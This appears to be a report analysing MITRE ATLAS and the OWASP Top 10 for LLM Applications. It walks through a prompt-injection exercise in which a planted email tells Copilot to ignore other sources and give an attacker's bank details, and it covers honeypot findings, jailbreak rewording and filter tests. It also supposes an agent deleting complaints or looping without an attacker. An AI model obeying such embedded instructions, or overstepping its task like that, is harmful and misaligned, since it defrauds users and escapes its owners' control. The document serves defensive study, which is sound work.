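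All 16 descriptions begin with "The adversary is", followed in most cases by "trying to". This wording covers criminals, pranksters, competitors and researchers testing an employer's product. An adversary does not have to break any access rule, since a paying customer's queries can count as AI Model Access. Nor does an adversary have to know any machine learning, since more than a quarter of the techniques and sub-techniques, such as searching for badly stored passwords, apply only to ordinary company systems.

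The wording requires an adversary who has a goal and is separate from the system under attack. This excludes accidents, such as wind blowing down a stop sign or a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room. It also excludes an honest user whose clumsy request confuses a model. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers that case, but the ATLAS entry starts with an adversary who writes malicious prompts. The wording would still allow an adversary that isn't human. One could write "the agent is trying to steal account names and passwords" and keep the rest of the matrix, but MITRE has not done so.

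### Platforms and maturity

Each technique has a platform field, which lists the kinds of system it applies to: enterprise (ordinary company IT), predictive AI, generative AI or agentic AI. Many techniques apply to several kinds, such as poisoned training data, which can harm all three kinds of AI. Twenty-seven techniques and sub-techniques apply only to agentic AI. The labels are not always reliable. For example, MITRE assigns the use of a stolen browser login to predictive AI only, although the entry is about chat histories and the control panels of agents.

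The maturity field, added in September 2025, records how much evidence there is that a technique works. "Feasible" means it has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system in a demonstration or an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in an actual incident.

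MITRE rates 18 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques (10%) as feasible, just over half as demonstrated, and a little under 40% as realized. Most of the catalogue therefore describes techniques that people have shown to be possible but that, by MITRE's rating, no real attacker has yet used.

Some ratings are lower than the evidence supports. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing has the lowest rating, feasible, but its entry cites many reported frauds. In one, a fake video call with a chief financial officer reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The share of techniques rated realized is therefore best read as a minimum.

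MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the first 30, which cover events from 2016 to 2024, 23 are exercises and seven are incidents:

- Somebody flooded the virus-sharing service VirusTotal with altered samples of one family of ransomware.
- Two people deceived the facial-recognition system of a Shanghai tax office, sent out invoices through its tax system from a fake company, and collected $77 million.
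- Outside researchers got into the code repository of Clearview AI.
- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be abusive.
- An attacker slipped a malicious package into a test version of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch.
- A man in wigs deceived the identity-checking company ID.me and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.
- Attackers took over computers running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads, that their owners had left open to the internet.

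By MITRE's labels, fewer than a quarter of those 30 case studies were real attacks, although a vendor's glossary, CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". Most of the systems were real, and the exercises include attacks on Google Translate, ChatGPT and several commercial malware detectors. The labels also involve some judgement. MITRE counts Clearview as an incident, although researchers found the security hole. It counts MathGPT, a public website that turned mathematics questions into code, as an exercise, although the man who attacked it obtained its secret key for the model GPT-3 and disrupted its service before he told the owners.

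None of the seven incidents involves prompt injection. The early cases of hiding instructions in content that a model would read, including those against Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, are all exercises. In July 2026 MITRE still rated this indirect form of prompt injection as "demonstrated" and only the direct form as "realized".

### One email to Copilot

Another of those exercises shows how ATLAS divides an attack into steps. In August 2024 researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, set out to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. Copilot answers questions about a company's business by searching the company's documents and email and passing what it finds to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search included email from outside the company, so a stranger could get text into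 the model's input by sending a message.

The researchers wrote an email that answered, in advance, a question about the supplier's bank details. In the exercise, the account number they gave belonged to the attacker. They also addressed Copilot directly in the email, apologising for having left something out of its instructions, telling it to ignore every other source, explaining how to cite the email, and thanking it for being so understanding.

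The table matches each step with the ATLAS entry whose definition it fits.

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that Copilot searches incoming email | Reconnaissance | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
| Learn the names and marks that Copilot uses internally for its search function, emails and sources | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information |
| Write a passage that an employee's question will bring up | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting |
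| Write the instructions to Copilot | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| Send the email | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Leave it in the company's index until somebody asks | Persistence | RAG Poisoning |
| Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Copilot treats part of the email as a separate document | Defense Evasion | False RAG Entry Injection |
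| Copilot cites the email as its source, so the answer looks sound | Defense Evasion | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations |
| The employee pays the attacker | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm |

Zenity's researchers demonstrated the attack up to the false answer with its citation. A payment would have followed, but the case study does not report one. Microsoft said it was investigating and continuing to improve its protections.

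A technique in ATLAS is more general than the email and more specific than "prompt injection". The wording of the email would be useless against another product, but an attacker could poison the index of any assistant that searches its owner's mail. Splitting the attack into techniques also gives a defender several places to stop it. The company could keep strangers' emails out of the index, Microsoft could remove text that imitates Copilot's markings, and the finance department could call the supplier before paying.

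ATLAS's standard mitigation Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, which recommends that a person approve what an agent does, would not have been enough by itself. Copilot didn't need to move any money in this attack, because the false citation was meant to convince the employee to do it. ATLAS has no field for how often an attack succeeds or how much damage it does, so the matrix is of little help to a company deciding which of these steps to worry about first.

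### How an entry gets in

MITRE bases ATLAS entries on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups, according to its fact sheet. Much of this material comes from outside MITRE. Users can submit case studies, and the data repository has a guide for contributors. MITRE included one submitted case study in its September 2025 update. Larger additions come through Secure AI, MITRE's project with member companies. Cunningham (2026) lists the project's results as new techniques, mitigations and case studies, a maturity filter, and work on rapid response and on emulating attacks.

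The maturity scale in effect requires that somebody has made a technique work, if only in a laboratory. A good argument that an attack should be possible is not enough.

The techniques for agents show what this collaboration produces. MITRE developed the first large group with Zenity. Vectra AI counts 14 additions and dates them to October 2025, and 14 entries in the file have a creation date of September 30, 2025. Seven are techniques and seven are sub-techniques. They cover five kinds of activity:

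- **Finding out what an agent can do.** The attacker looks for its data sources, its tools and the events that set it off, such as an incoming email.
- **Changing its behaviour for good.** The attacker plants instructions in its memory or in a long conversation, or alters its configuration file.
- **Stealing passwords and keys.** These may be in the agent's configuration or in documents that it can search.
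- **Collecting data.** The attacker asks the agent for material that an ordinary user could not open.
- **Getting the data out.** The agent itself sends the material, for example in an email or by updating a customer record.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, MITRE added further techniques to the group for planting instructions that wait for a later event, building web pages to trick agents into clicking, destroying data through an agent's tools, and using a victim's own agent to carry out an intruder's commands. In 2026 MITRE worked mostly on poisoned tools, which are add-ons whose behavior differs from their description. One entry describes an email tool that sends each message as requested but also adds the attacker as a hidden recipient. MITRE rates that technique as realized and cites the security company Koi's report of such a backdoor.

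Some of these attacks look the same to the victim, so MITRE has written rules for telling them apart. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious instruction that it has read. If the instruction was in a database that the company trusts, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If it arrived through a form or mailbox open to the public, the technique may also be Prompt Infiltration. If the agent found it on the attacker's own website, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise instead, and if it came in the answer from a tampered tool, it may be AI Agent Tool Poisoning. Classifying attacks by the route the text took is useful to defenders, who have to guard each route separately, but an analyst who has only the agent's output cannot tell which technique was used.

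### What vendors contribute

The cloud-security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen credentials to run up charges on other people's language models, and estimated the worst-case cost at $46,000 a day for a single model from Anthropic's Claude 2 series. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed private registries of software images, containing over 1,000 AI models. A university group would have trouble collecting such evidence, and MITRE's catalogue would be much thinner without it. Security companies carried out at least nine of the 23 early exercises.

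Vendors that contribute to ATLAS have products to sell, as they do at OWASP. They can tilt the catalogue in their favour without inventing anything, by looking for problems their products address and reporting them in more detail than other problems receive. Zenity helped write the techniques for agents and also carried out the exercise on Copilot. In July 2026, MITRE listed 13 of the 14 entries from September 2025 as demonstrated and one as realized. Either attackers made little use of these techniques during those ten months, when the use of agents grew rapidly, or nobody updated the ratings. The deepfake phishing example shows that ratings can become outdated.

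Readers can correct for some of this bias because each case study in the file names the attacker and the target. The Copilot case study, for example, names Zenity as the attacker. Technique entries include a maturity rating but don't record who proposed the technique. On balance, the vendors' evidence that these attacks work is good, since others can repeat a demonstration on a real product. The number of entries on a subject is much weaker evidence of how common the attacks are, because it partly reflects who took part.

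### Following the attacks

The main criticism of ATLAS is that a catalogue of documented attacks is always late. An attack enters the matrix only after somebody has carried it out, somebody has published it and MITRE has written it up. Until then, defenders who rely on the matrix are not looking for it. The dates in the file show this delay for the earlier years. Zenity presented the Copilot attack on August 8, 2024, and MITRE created the entry for RAG Poisoning seven months later, on March 12, 2025. A November 2023 exercise against Google's Bard became a case study after 17 months.

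MITRE has responded by releasing new data monthly. Its maturity scale also lets it include a technique that has worked only in research, without waiting for a real attack. It has also begun to investigate new products soon after they become popular. In February, Sundar (2026) published MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent with its own hub where users share tools. Six entries in the file probably came from that investigation. They date from January 30, ten days before it was published, and include links that give a website access to an agent on the user's computer, and poisoned agent tools.

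The delay seems to have shrunk. On November 3, 2025, Microsoft described a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's API, hidden in normal traffic. MITRE created an entry for this technique on December 24, about seven weeks later. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the pace of releases.

Publishing faster can't remove the delay entirely, because ATLAS still lists a technique only after somebody has used it in an attack. Only one entry in ten rests on research alone. This requirement is reasonable, because the catalogue's users have limited time and would otherwise have to prepare for attacks that may never work. But it also makes a technique's absence from ATLAS poor evidence that the technique is harmless.

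### Decoys on the open internet

Exercises show only what attackers could do, and incidents become known only when someone notices and reports them. A honeypot avoids both problems. It is a decoy computer with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is worth investigating. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) used honeypots to study what strangers do to exposed language-model servers, with the ATLAS tactics as their framework.

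The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama does not require a login by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices showed nearly 20,000 copies open to the public. The decoys had no model behind them. The simpler version gave fixed answers. The more elaborate one remembered each visitor for 30 minutes and kept track of which models the visitor had supposedly installed. It could also repeat a phrase or do a sum, because many visitors asked for that, presumably to check that a model was answering. Both versions paused before replying, for up to 54 seconds when a real server would have had to load a model.

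Elzer and colleagues ran each version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and on a university network, for a total of four decoys. Over 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one decoy and 8% contacted all four. The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because a single address sent 63,690 of them, more than a fifth of the total, while the median address sent two or three.

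Most of the traffic came from automated programs that looked for servers, identified the software and listed the available models. In ATLAS, these activities belong to Reconnaissance and Discovery. A smaller part consisted of attempts to do harm, most of which also have an obvious place in the matrix.

| What visitors tried | Closest entry in ATLAS | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit flaws in the server software to reach other files or systems | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Initial Access |
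| Run their own commands on the server | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Execution |
| Override the model's instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Execution |
| Extract information from the model | LLM Data Leakage | Exfiltration |
| Exhaust the server's resources | Denial of AI Service | Impact |

Some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency, which is harder to classify. MITRE's entry on running up a victim's costs distinguishes that attack from "resource hijacking", in which the attacker uses the victim's computers for their own purposes. But the July 2026 release has no entry for resource hijacking, so the mining attempts fall under the very broad External Harms entry. The gap is small, but it concerns a common criminal use of compromised computers.

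The study is good evidence that strangers constantly look for exposed models and that some of them attack, but it can't show how common the later tactics are. The decoy gave intruders no company network to enter and no real model to steal, so Lateral Movement and most of Exfiltration could hardly have appeared. Not every visitor was hostile, since security companies and researchers also scan the internet. An unprotected server is also a very different target from an assistant like Copilot, which an attacker reaches through somebody's inbox.

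The results could still improve the catalogue. In July MITRE rated Denial of AI Service as demonstrated and the techniques for running up costs as only feasible. The decoys recorded attempts to exhaust resources outside any exercise. MITRE would have to decide whether an attack on a decoy counts as an "incident", but such data don't depend on where a vendor sells its products or on whether victims are willing to report attacks.

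### Techniques without an attacker

A search of all 178 techniques and sub-techniques in release 2026.07 finds none that works without a human adversary. A few sub-techniques, such as Societal Harm, do not mention an adversary, but they belong to External Harms, whose entry begins with adversaries who abuse their access to a victim's system.

The technique "Deploy AI Agent", from January 2026, comes closest. An intruder starts an agent inside the victim's network, gives it a goal and tools, and lets it decide how to proceed. MITRE notes that this "also represents a loss of control for the adversary". Loss of control is a central concern in AI safety research, but here it is a drawback for the attacker.

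Failures that need no attacker do appear elsewhere in the file, as weaknesses an attacker can exploit or as possible signs of an attack. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and ATLAS has one technique for finding such names and another for publishing malicious software under them. Distributional shift, one of the unintended failures in Kumar and colleagues' list, appears in ATLAS as "drift", which should be monitored because it may be a sign of tampering.

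Alignment is one of the 37 mitigations in ATLAS, alongside defences such as encryption and access controls. MITRE describes alignment as training that guides a model towards human values and goals and, for an agent, keeps its actions within the task it was given. It belongs on the list because an aligned model is presumably harder for an attacker to turn against its owner. However, the ATLAS techniques don't include an agent stepping outside its task without an attacker's involvement.

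If a stranger's email makes the office assistant delete complaints, the technique is Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which MITRE rates as realized. ATLAS has no technique for the case where the assistant deletes them because its owner asked for fewer open complaints. Several of the mitigations would help in both cases, including human approval for serious actions and permissions no wider than the job requires. But MITRE advises red teams to build their tests from the adversary behaviour in ATLAS. A company that followed this advice would test whether an outsider could make the assistant delete complaints, but might never test what the assistant does when its owner asks for fewer of them.

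## Ranking the worst weaknesses: the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

Unlike ATLAS, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks its entries by importance. OWASP has published three editions, for 2023, 2025 and 2026. A vote among practitioners determined the order of the first two. For the third, OWASP also counted incidents, and the first-place entry's rank in that count differed sharply from its rank in the vote.

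### From 43 proposals to ten entries

For the first edition, a working group of nearly 500 people spent about a month proposing weaknesses. By OWASP's count, members wrote up 43 of them (other accounts say more than 45), then voted in several rounds to reduce the list to ten. Small teams revised each entry, and OWASP opened the text to public comment. The voters had little experience to draw on. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the risks had been purely theoretical at the time.

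OWASP ranked the 2025 edition by vote as well, according to Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for AI agents. The table follows the order and names of the 2026 edition.

| Entry | What it covers | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data gets out through a channel nobody authorised | 6 | 2 | 2 | None |
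| Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 8 | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from another source turns out to be compromised | 5 | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model, often with a hidden trigger | 3 | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets somebody copy the model | 4 | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
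| Misinformation | A wrong answer looks credible enough for a person or program to act on it | 9 | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions that users do not normally see | Not listed | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The similarity search that picks text for the model has flaws | Not listed | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

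Several entries had narrower names in 2023. Misinformation was called Overreliance, and Unbounded Consumption was called Model Denial of Service. OWASP also removed two 2023 entries, merging Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and splitting Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency (what a tool may do) and Supply Chain (where the tool came from).

All three entries that rose in 2026 can do harm without an attacker. This is obvious for Misinformation, and OWASP wrote Excessive Agency to cover any cause. For Unbounded Consumption, OWASP stresses that an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost, but Eilon Cohen, head of research at the security company Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop has the same effect. One request can turn into hundreds of operations, all of which add to the bill.

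Improper Output Handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened it to cover, among other things, insecure code that AI assistants write. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped only because everything above it had become more urgent. Five entries overtook it, and two of them, on hidden context and embeddings, themselves fell a place. Patel may be right, but the ranking can't confirm his explanation, because it would look the same if developers had become better at checking output.

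Limiting the list to ten entries also affects the ranking. OWASP added several new kinds of attack to existing entries because it thought narrow new categories would make the list too fragmented. This keeps the list short, but a broad entry gets more votes and covers more incidents than a narrow one. If OWASP had split Excessive Agency into three entries, one for each cause, perhaps none of them would have ranked third.

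Each identifier is tied to a rank, so its meaning can change between editions. This is a nuisance for anyone who has written one into a contract or a test report. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. CVE and CWE numbers, by contrast, keep their meaning. For a while it was also hard to tell which edition of the list was current. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that on August 12, nine days after the date on the new edition's download page, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

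### Prompt injection

OWASP defines prompt injection by its effect on the model, so the input can take almost any form, including typed text, an image, a recording, a tool's output or an entry in the model's long-term memory. The input doesn't have to be readable or even visible to people.

In direct injection, the input comes from the user or someone with the user's access. An employee might tell the office assistant to ignore its rules and print the payroll. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules, is one kind of direct injection. Indirect injection, as in the invoice with hidden white text, is harder for a company to police because the attacker needs no account and the employee who asked the assistant to process the invoice has done nothing wrong.

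The harm from an injection depends on the product around the model. If the assistant has a long-term memory, one successful injection can taint every later conversation that draws on that memory. If the assistant has tools, an injection can make it send a payment or delete a file. The 2026 edition also covers instructions inside images and audio in more detail, which a filter built for text would miss.

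Filters that block incoming text that looks like an attack help, but they check wording, and whether an instruction is legitimate often depends on who gave it. "Send the customer list to this address" is an ordinary request from the head of sales but an attack if it comes from a stranger. The model receives both in the same stream of text, and its design doesn't force it to treat them differently.

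Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that, as a result, "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". A low probability of success per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose, for example, that a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of 200 attempts is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

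Wilson recalls that when the list first came out, prompt injection seemed as avoidable as SQL injection. Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable, and says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

OWASP therefore advises limiting what a fooled model can do. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the new edition, quotes OWASP's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, told ReversingLabs that with such limits "you've turned a breach into a log entry". The office assistant, for example, might be allowed to open only the records of the customer whose message it is answering, and to send files outside the company only with a person's approval. The white text might still fool it, but it would have one customer's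 details to give away instead of the whole list.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with this in principle but predicts that most security professionals will misread it and add more gates and approval steps. But an agent's behaviour emerges only as it runs, so nobody can inspect and approve it beforehand as they would a finished program. Maccherone would rather detect failures quickly, trace their causes and let the system adapt.

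This is a fair objection to long chains of approvals, but a weaker one to limits on access, because a company can restrict which records a password opens without predicting what the agent will do. Quick detection also can't remedy irreversible harm, such as the leak of a customer list to a stranger.

### Excessive agency

The Excessive Agency entry best supports the advice on containment. It applies regardless of why the model misbehaved. OWASP lists three causes of excessive agency, and the office assistant could have all of them.

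| Cause | What it means | In the office assistant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool can do more than the task needs | It needs only to read mail, but its email tool can also send and delete | Supply a tool that only reads |
| Excessive permissions | The account behind the tool has too much access | It looks up orders through an account that can also change and erase them | Use an account that can only look things up |
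| Excessive autonomy | The model can take serious actions without a check | It issues a large refund and nobody confirms it | Require approval for large refunds |

Excess functions, permissions and autonomy are easy to confuse because each can lead to the same deleted file, but each needs a different fix. A developer removes an excess function by changing the tool, an administrator removes an excess permission by changing the account, and the company reduces excess autonomy by changing how it arranges the work.

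Respan describes a way to enforce these limits in which the model can only propose an action, such as refunding £4,000 to a customer. A separate program with fixed rules then checks who asked for the refund, which account it concerns and whether the sum is within the limit. If the refund passes, trusted code that holds the password to the payment system carries it out. A sentence in an email could lead the model to propose the refund, but it has no effect on the checking program, because that program doesn't interpret language.

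Excessive autonomy best explains the assistant that deletes complaints because its owner asked for fewer open ones. The assistant may have only the functions and permissions it needs, but a company could still require a person's approval before the assistant deletes many messages at once. A model that deletes complaints one at a time would stay within the limit and pass this check.

Maccherone disputes the entry's rise to third place, arguing that a system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", directed at the right thing. This argument assumes that someone can reliably direct the agent at the right thing, and OWASP advises developers not to assume that.

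### The vote and the incident record

For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to process the records, and 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gives about three-quarters of the weight to the vote and one-quarter to the incidents. The project's leaders said that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

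The two sources agreed about Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency. In a comment that OWASP published, Michael Bargury of Zenity called Excessive Agency the risk where expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Zenity sells security for agents, so it benefits from that entry's rise. The incident data are a useful addition because a vendor can influence a vote more easily than thousands of public records.

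The vote and the incident record differed most on two other entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not make the top ten by number of incidents. (OWASP must therefore have sorted the incidents into more than ten categories.) Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by number of incidents.

The published order is hard to derive from the stated weights. Suppose OWASP had ranked the entries by votes, ranked them again by incidents, and averaged the two ranks with weights of 75% and 25%. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so its score would be:

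0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

An entry that came second in both rankings would score 2.0 and take first place. The next table extends the example to four entries. Its vote and incident ranks are illustrative and based only on OWASP's descriptions.

| Entry | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents | Average at 75% and 25% | Average at 50% and 50% | Published place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
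| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 7 |

Averaging the ranks would put Misinformation in about the right place, but prompt injection would be third. On these figures, prompt injection would stay first only if incidents counted for less than 10% of the ranking. If they counted for half, Misinformation would overtake it.

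OWASP may instead have combined scores, which preserve the size of a lead. Suppose each entry gets up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the incidents. If prompt injection had 95 and 5, its total would be 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5. If disclosure had 75 and 45, its total would be 67.5, and injection would stay first. But if disclosure had 85 from the vote, its total would be 75, and it would rank first. With these weights, an entry stays ahead of another if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident data. These figures are invented too, but a large enough lead in the vote for prompt injection could explain the published order.

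The leaders may instead have used their judgement. Respan, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the weights, but none gives the scores to which OWASP applied them, and their explanations differ. ReversingLabs writes that the balance between vote and data determines every place on the list, which suggests a calculation. Invicti attributes prompt injection's first place mainly to what OWASP calls a "defense effect", the idea that strong defences keep the incident count low. This may just be a comment on a calculated result, but if it was the leaders' reason for keeping prompt injection first, they set aside the incident data in the case where it differed most from the vote.

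The weights are easier to defend as cautious than as accurate. The leaders' concern about a noisy year is reasonable, but votes have their own errors, which may persist from year to year. Most voters work in security, where their training and employers direct their attention to attackers, so they may well underrate failures that involve no attacker. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote records what practitioners worry about, while the incident data record what has caused harm. If the two measure different things, their average is hard to interpret.

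A raw count of incidents also ignores how bad each one was. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. That would count as one incident, and so would the theft of a customer database. Misinformation could be very common and still do less total damage than prompt injection. It could also do more, since an agent that acts on a wrong answer may change a working system before anyone reads the answer.

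### Why there are so few recorded injections

In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP writes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is a plausible explanation for why injection ranks first despite the low incident count. But practitioners may also be overestimating the risk, and the low count alone can't show which explanation is right. A high count would also have supported first place, so on OWASP's reading almost any number of incidents would have been consistent with the vote.

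The databases may also miss injections or record them as something else. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | If defences stop most attacks | If practitioners overestimate the risk | If the databases miss or relabel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the logs of deployed products | Many, nearly all unsuccessful | Few | Many, some successful |
| Injections at companies with weak defences | Common | Rare | Common, but mostly unpublished |
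| Authorised tests of well-defended products | Nearly all fail | Some succeed, but few criminals try the same thing | Some succeed, as do some criminals |
| Incidents filed under other entries | Few began with an injection | Few began with an injection | Many began with an injection |

The last of these checks would probably be the most useful, because OWASP already has the records. An injection is a way into a system, and the harm that follows usually belongs under another entry. If the white text on the invoice makes the assistant send out the customer list, a report of the incident could count as Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency. A classifier that assigns each report one label will often label it by the harm, since the victim is surer of what was lost than of how it happened. Re-reading a random sample of the disclosure and agency reports would show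 how many began with an injection. There could also be injections among the 1,075 records with too little detail to classify, which probably include reports where the only detail is that a chatbot leaked data.

Databases also record some failures more readily than others. A vulnerability database mainly covers flaws in products that other people use and need to fix. A company that discovers an injection in its in-house assistant can repair it and tell no one. The company may also never discover the injection, because the attacker often wants an answer that looks normal, as in Zenity's exercise with Copilot. Misinformation is easier to notice. If a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the other side will look it up, and a journalist may report it. These differences would lower the count for injection and raise it for misinformation.

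Researchers' interest, by contrast, should have pushed the count for prompt injection up. Prompt injection is the best-known weakness of language models, and security researchers like to publish examples of it. A vulnerability database accepts a flaw that a researcher has found before any criminal uses it. This makes prompt injection's low position more puzzling.

Some evidence suggests that strong defences are not the whole explanation. Practitioners ranked injection first in 2023, when by Wilson's account the risks were theoretical and there had been little time to build defences, so their opinion did not begin as a response to attacks they were already stopping. Wilson also says that attackers are now improving faster than models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that working defences keep the record low, at least if those defences are better models and filters.

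Containment might explain why few injection incidents are reported even though injections often succeed. If a model obeys a hidden instruction but has no permission to do any harm, there is nothing to report. But containment is also the remedy for Excessive Agency. If companies had limited their models enough to make injections harmless, we would expect few incidents of excessive agency too, but OWASP found enough of those to help move that entry up to third place. Perhaps the companies with good limits are not the ones that report incidents, or perhaps most of the excessive-agency incidents had no attacker. The incident reports could show whether either is true.

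Researchers have so far had limited opportunity to observe attackers directly. Elzer and colleagues ran honeypots that recorded attempts to override a model's instructions, but the honeypots imitated unprotected servers, not a company's assistant. AI companies and filter vendors have far better data on how many attempts they see and how many succeed. Publishing those figures would test OWASP's explanation better than another year of public incident reports.

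Strong defences probably explain part of the low count, and relabelling could explain at least as much. A stronger reason to keep injection near the top is that nobody has found a reliable way to make language models separate instructions from data, and companies are connecting the models to more and more tools. This argument may well be right, but it is based on what attackers could do rather than on incident data.

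### Which defences stop which attacks

If the count is low because of defences, it matters which defences work. Many security tests give a product one overall score, which doesn't show which protection stopped which attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to separate the protections' effects by attacking four versions of a simulated chatbot.

The first version had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which looked for eight text patterns typical of known attacks and answered with a fixed refusal. The third had only budget limits: a cap on the length of answers, a single permitted model, and no more than five requests a second from one address. The fourth had both the filter and the limits, and it also required a login to see the chatbot's list of tools and removed passwords and personal data from requests and answers.

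Maiorano chose 17 attacks in advance, covering five entries of OWASP's 2025 list. The other five entries, including Misinformation, need a different kind of test. Checking incoming requests cannot establish whether an answer is true, for example. The table shows how many times the testing program found a weakness in each version. One attack could produce several findings.

| Entry in the 2025 list | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget limits only | All defences |
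|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The filter stopped every injection and every attempt to extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but had no effect on the other three entries. Only the full set of defences dealt with Excessive Agency. Ten repetitions gave identical results, but this adds little evidence because the simulated chatbots always answered the same way.

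The column for budget limits needs more caution. A cap on length and speed removed 34 of the 40 findings, including all the injections, although that version had no filter and Maiorano had expected injections to get through. For information disclosure, the paper explains that the limit on requests cut off the testing program before it reached the step where data would leak. The same thing probably happened with the injections. The limit stopped a program that sent requests in quick succession, and an attacker who waited a second between messages would probably have succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't show that limiting requests protects a company's secrets.

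Maiorano then tested reworded versions of the attacks. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five new versions of each of 60 attack templates, with instructions to keep the intent but avoid the original's telltale words, such as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak. The share of attacks that the refusal filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for prompt injection and by 25 for system prompt leakage. The budget limits worked as well as before, once Maiorano had allowed for requests that the speed limit would have blocked anyway, since a cap on the length of an answer applies however the attacker words the question.

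The size of the drop is weak evidence about commercial filters, which are more elaborate than eight patterns, but one would expect some drop in any defence that relies on recognising words. A company could pass a fixed test with such a filter and still be vulnerable to anyone who rephrases the attack. If such filters were the main protection in use, they would not explain a low number of successful injections, because rewording an attack takes almost no effort.

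In a further test, Maiorano put a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the text filter. The combination blocked exactly the same share of attacks as the filter alone, so the model's own safety training made no measurable difference. Maiorano rightly draws no general conclusion about such training. The test used one older model in one configuration, and the same model had written the reworded attacks.

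The result for Excessive Agency is narrower than the entry's name suggests. The testing program looked for common addresses where a chatbot might publish its list of tools, and checked whether they required a login. This check is sensible, but requiring a login to see the list does not reduce the model's functions, permissions or autonomy. No attack in the set tested what a model did when given a task and tools.

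## Adding agents that misbehave without an attacker

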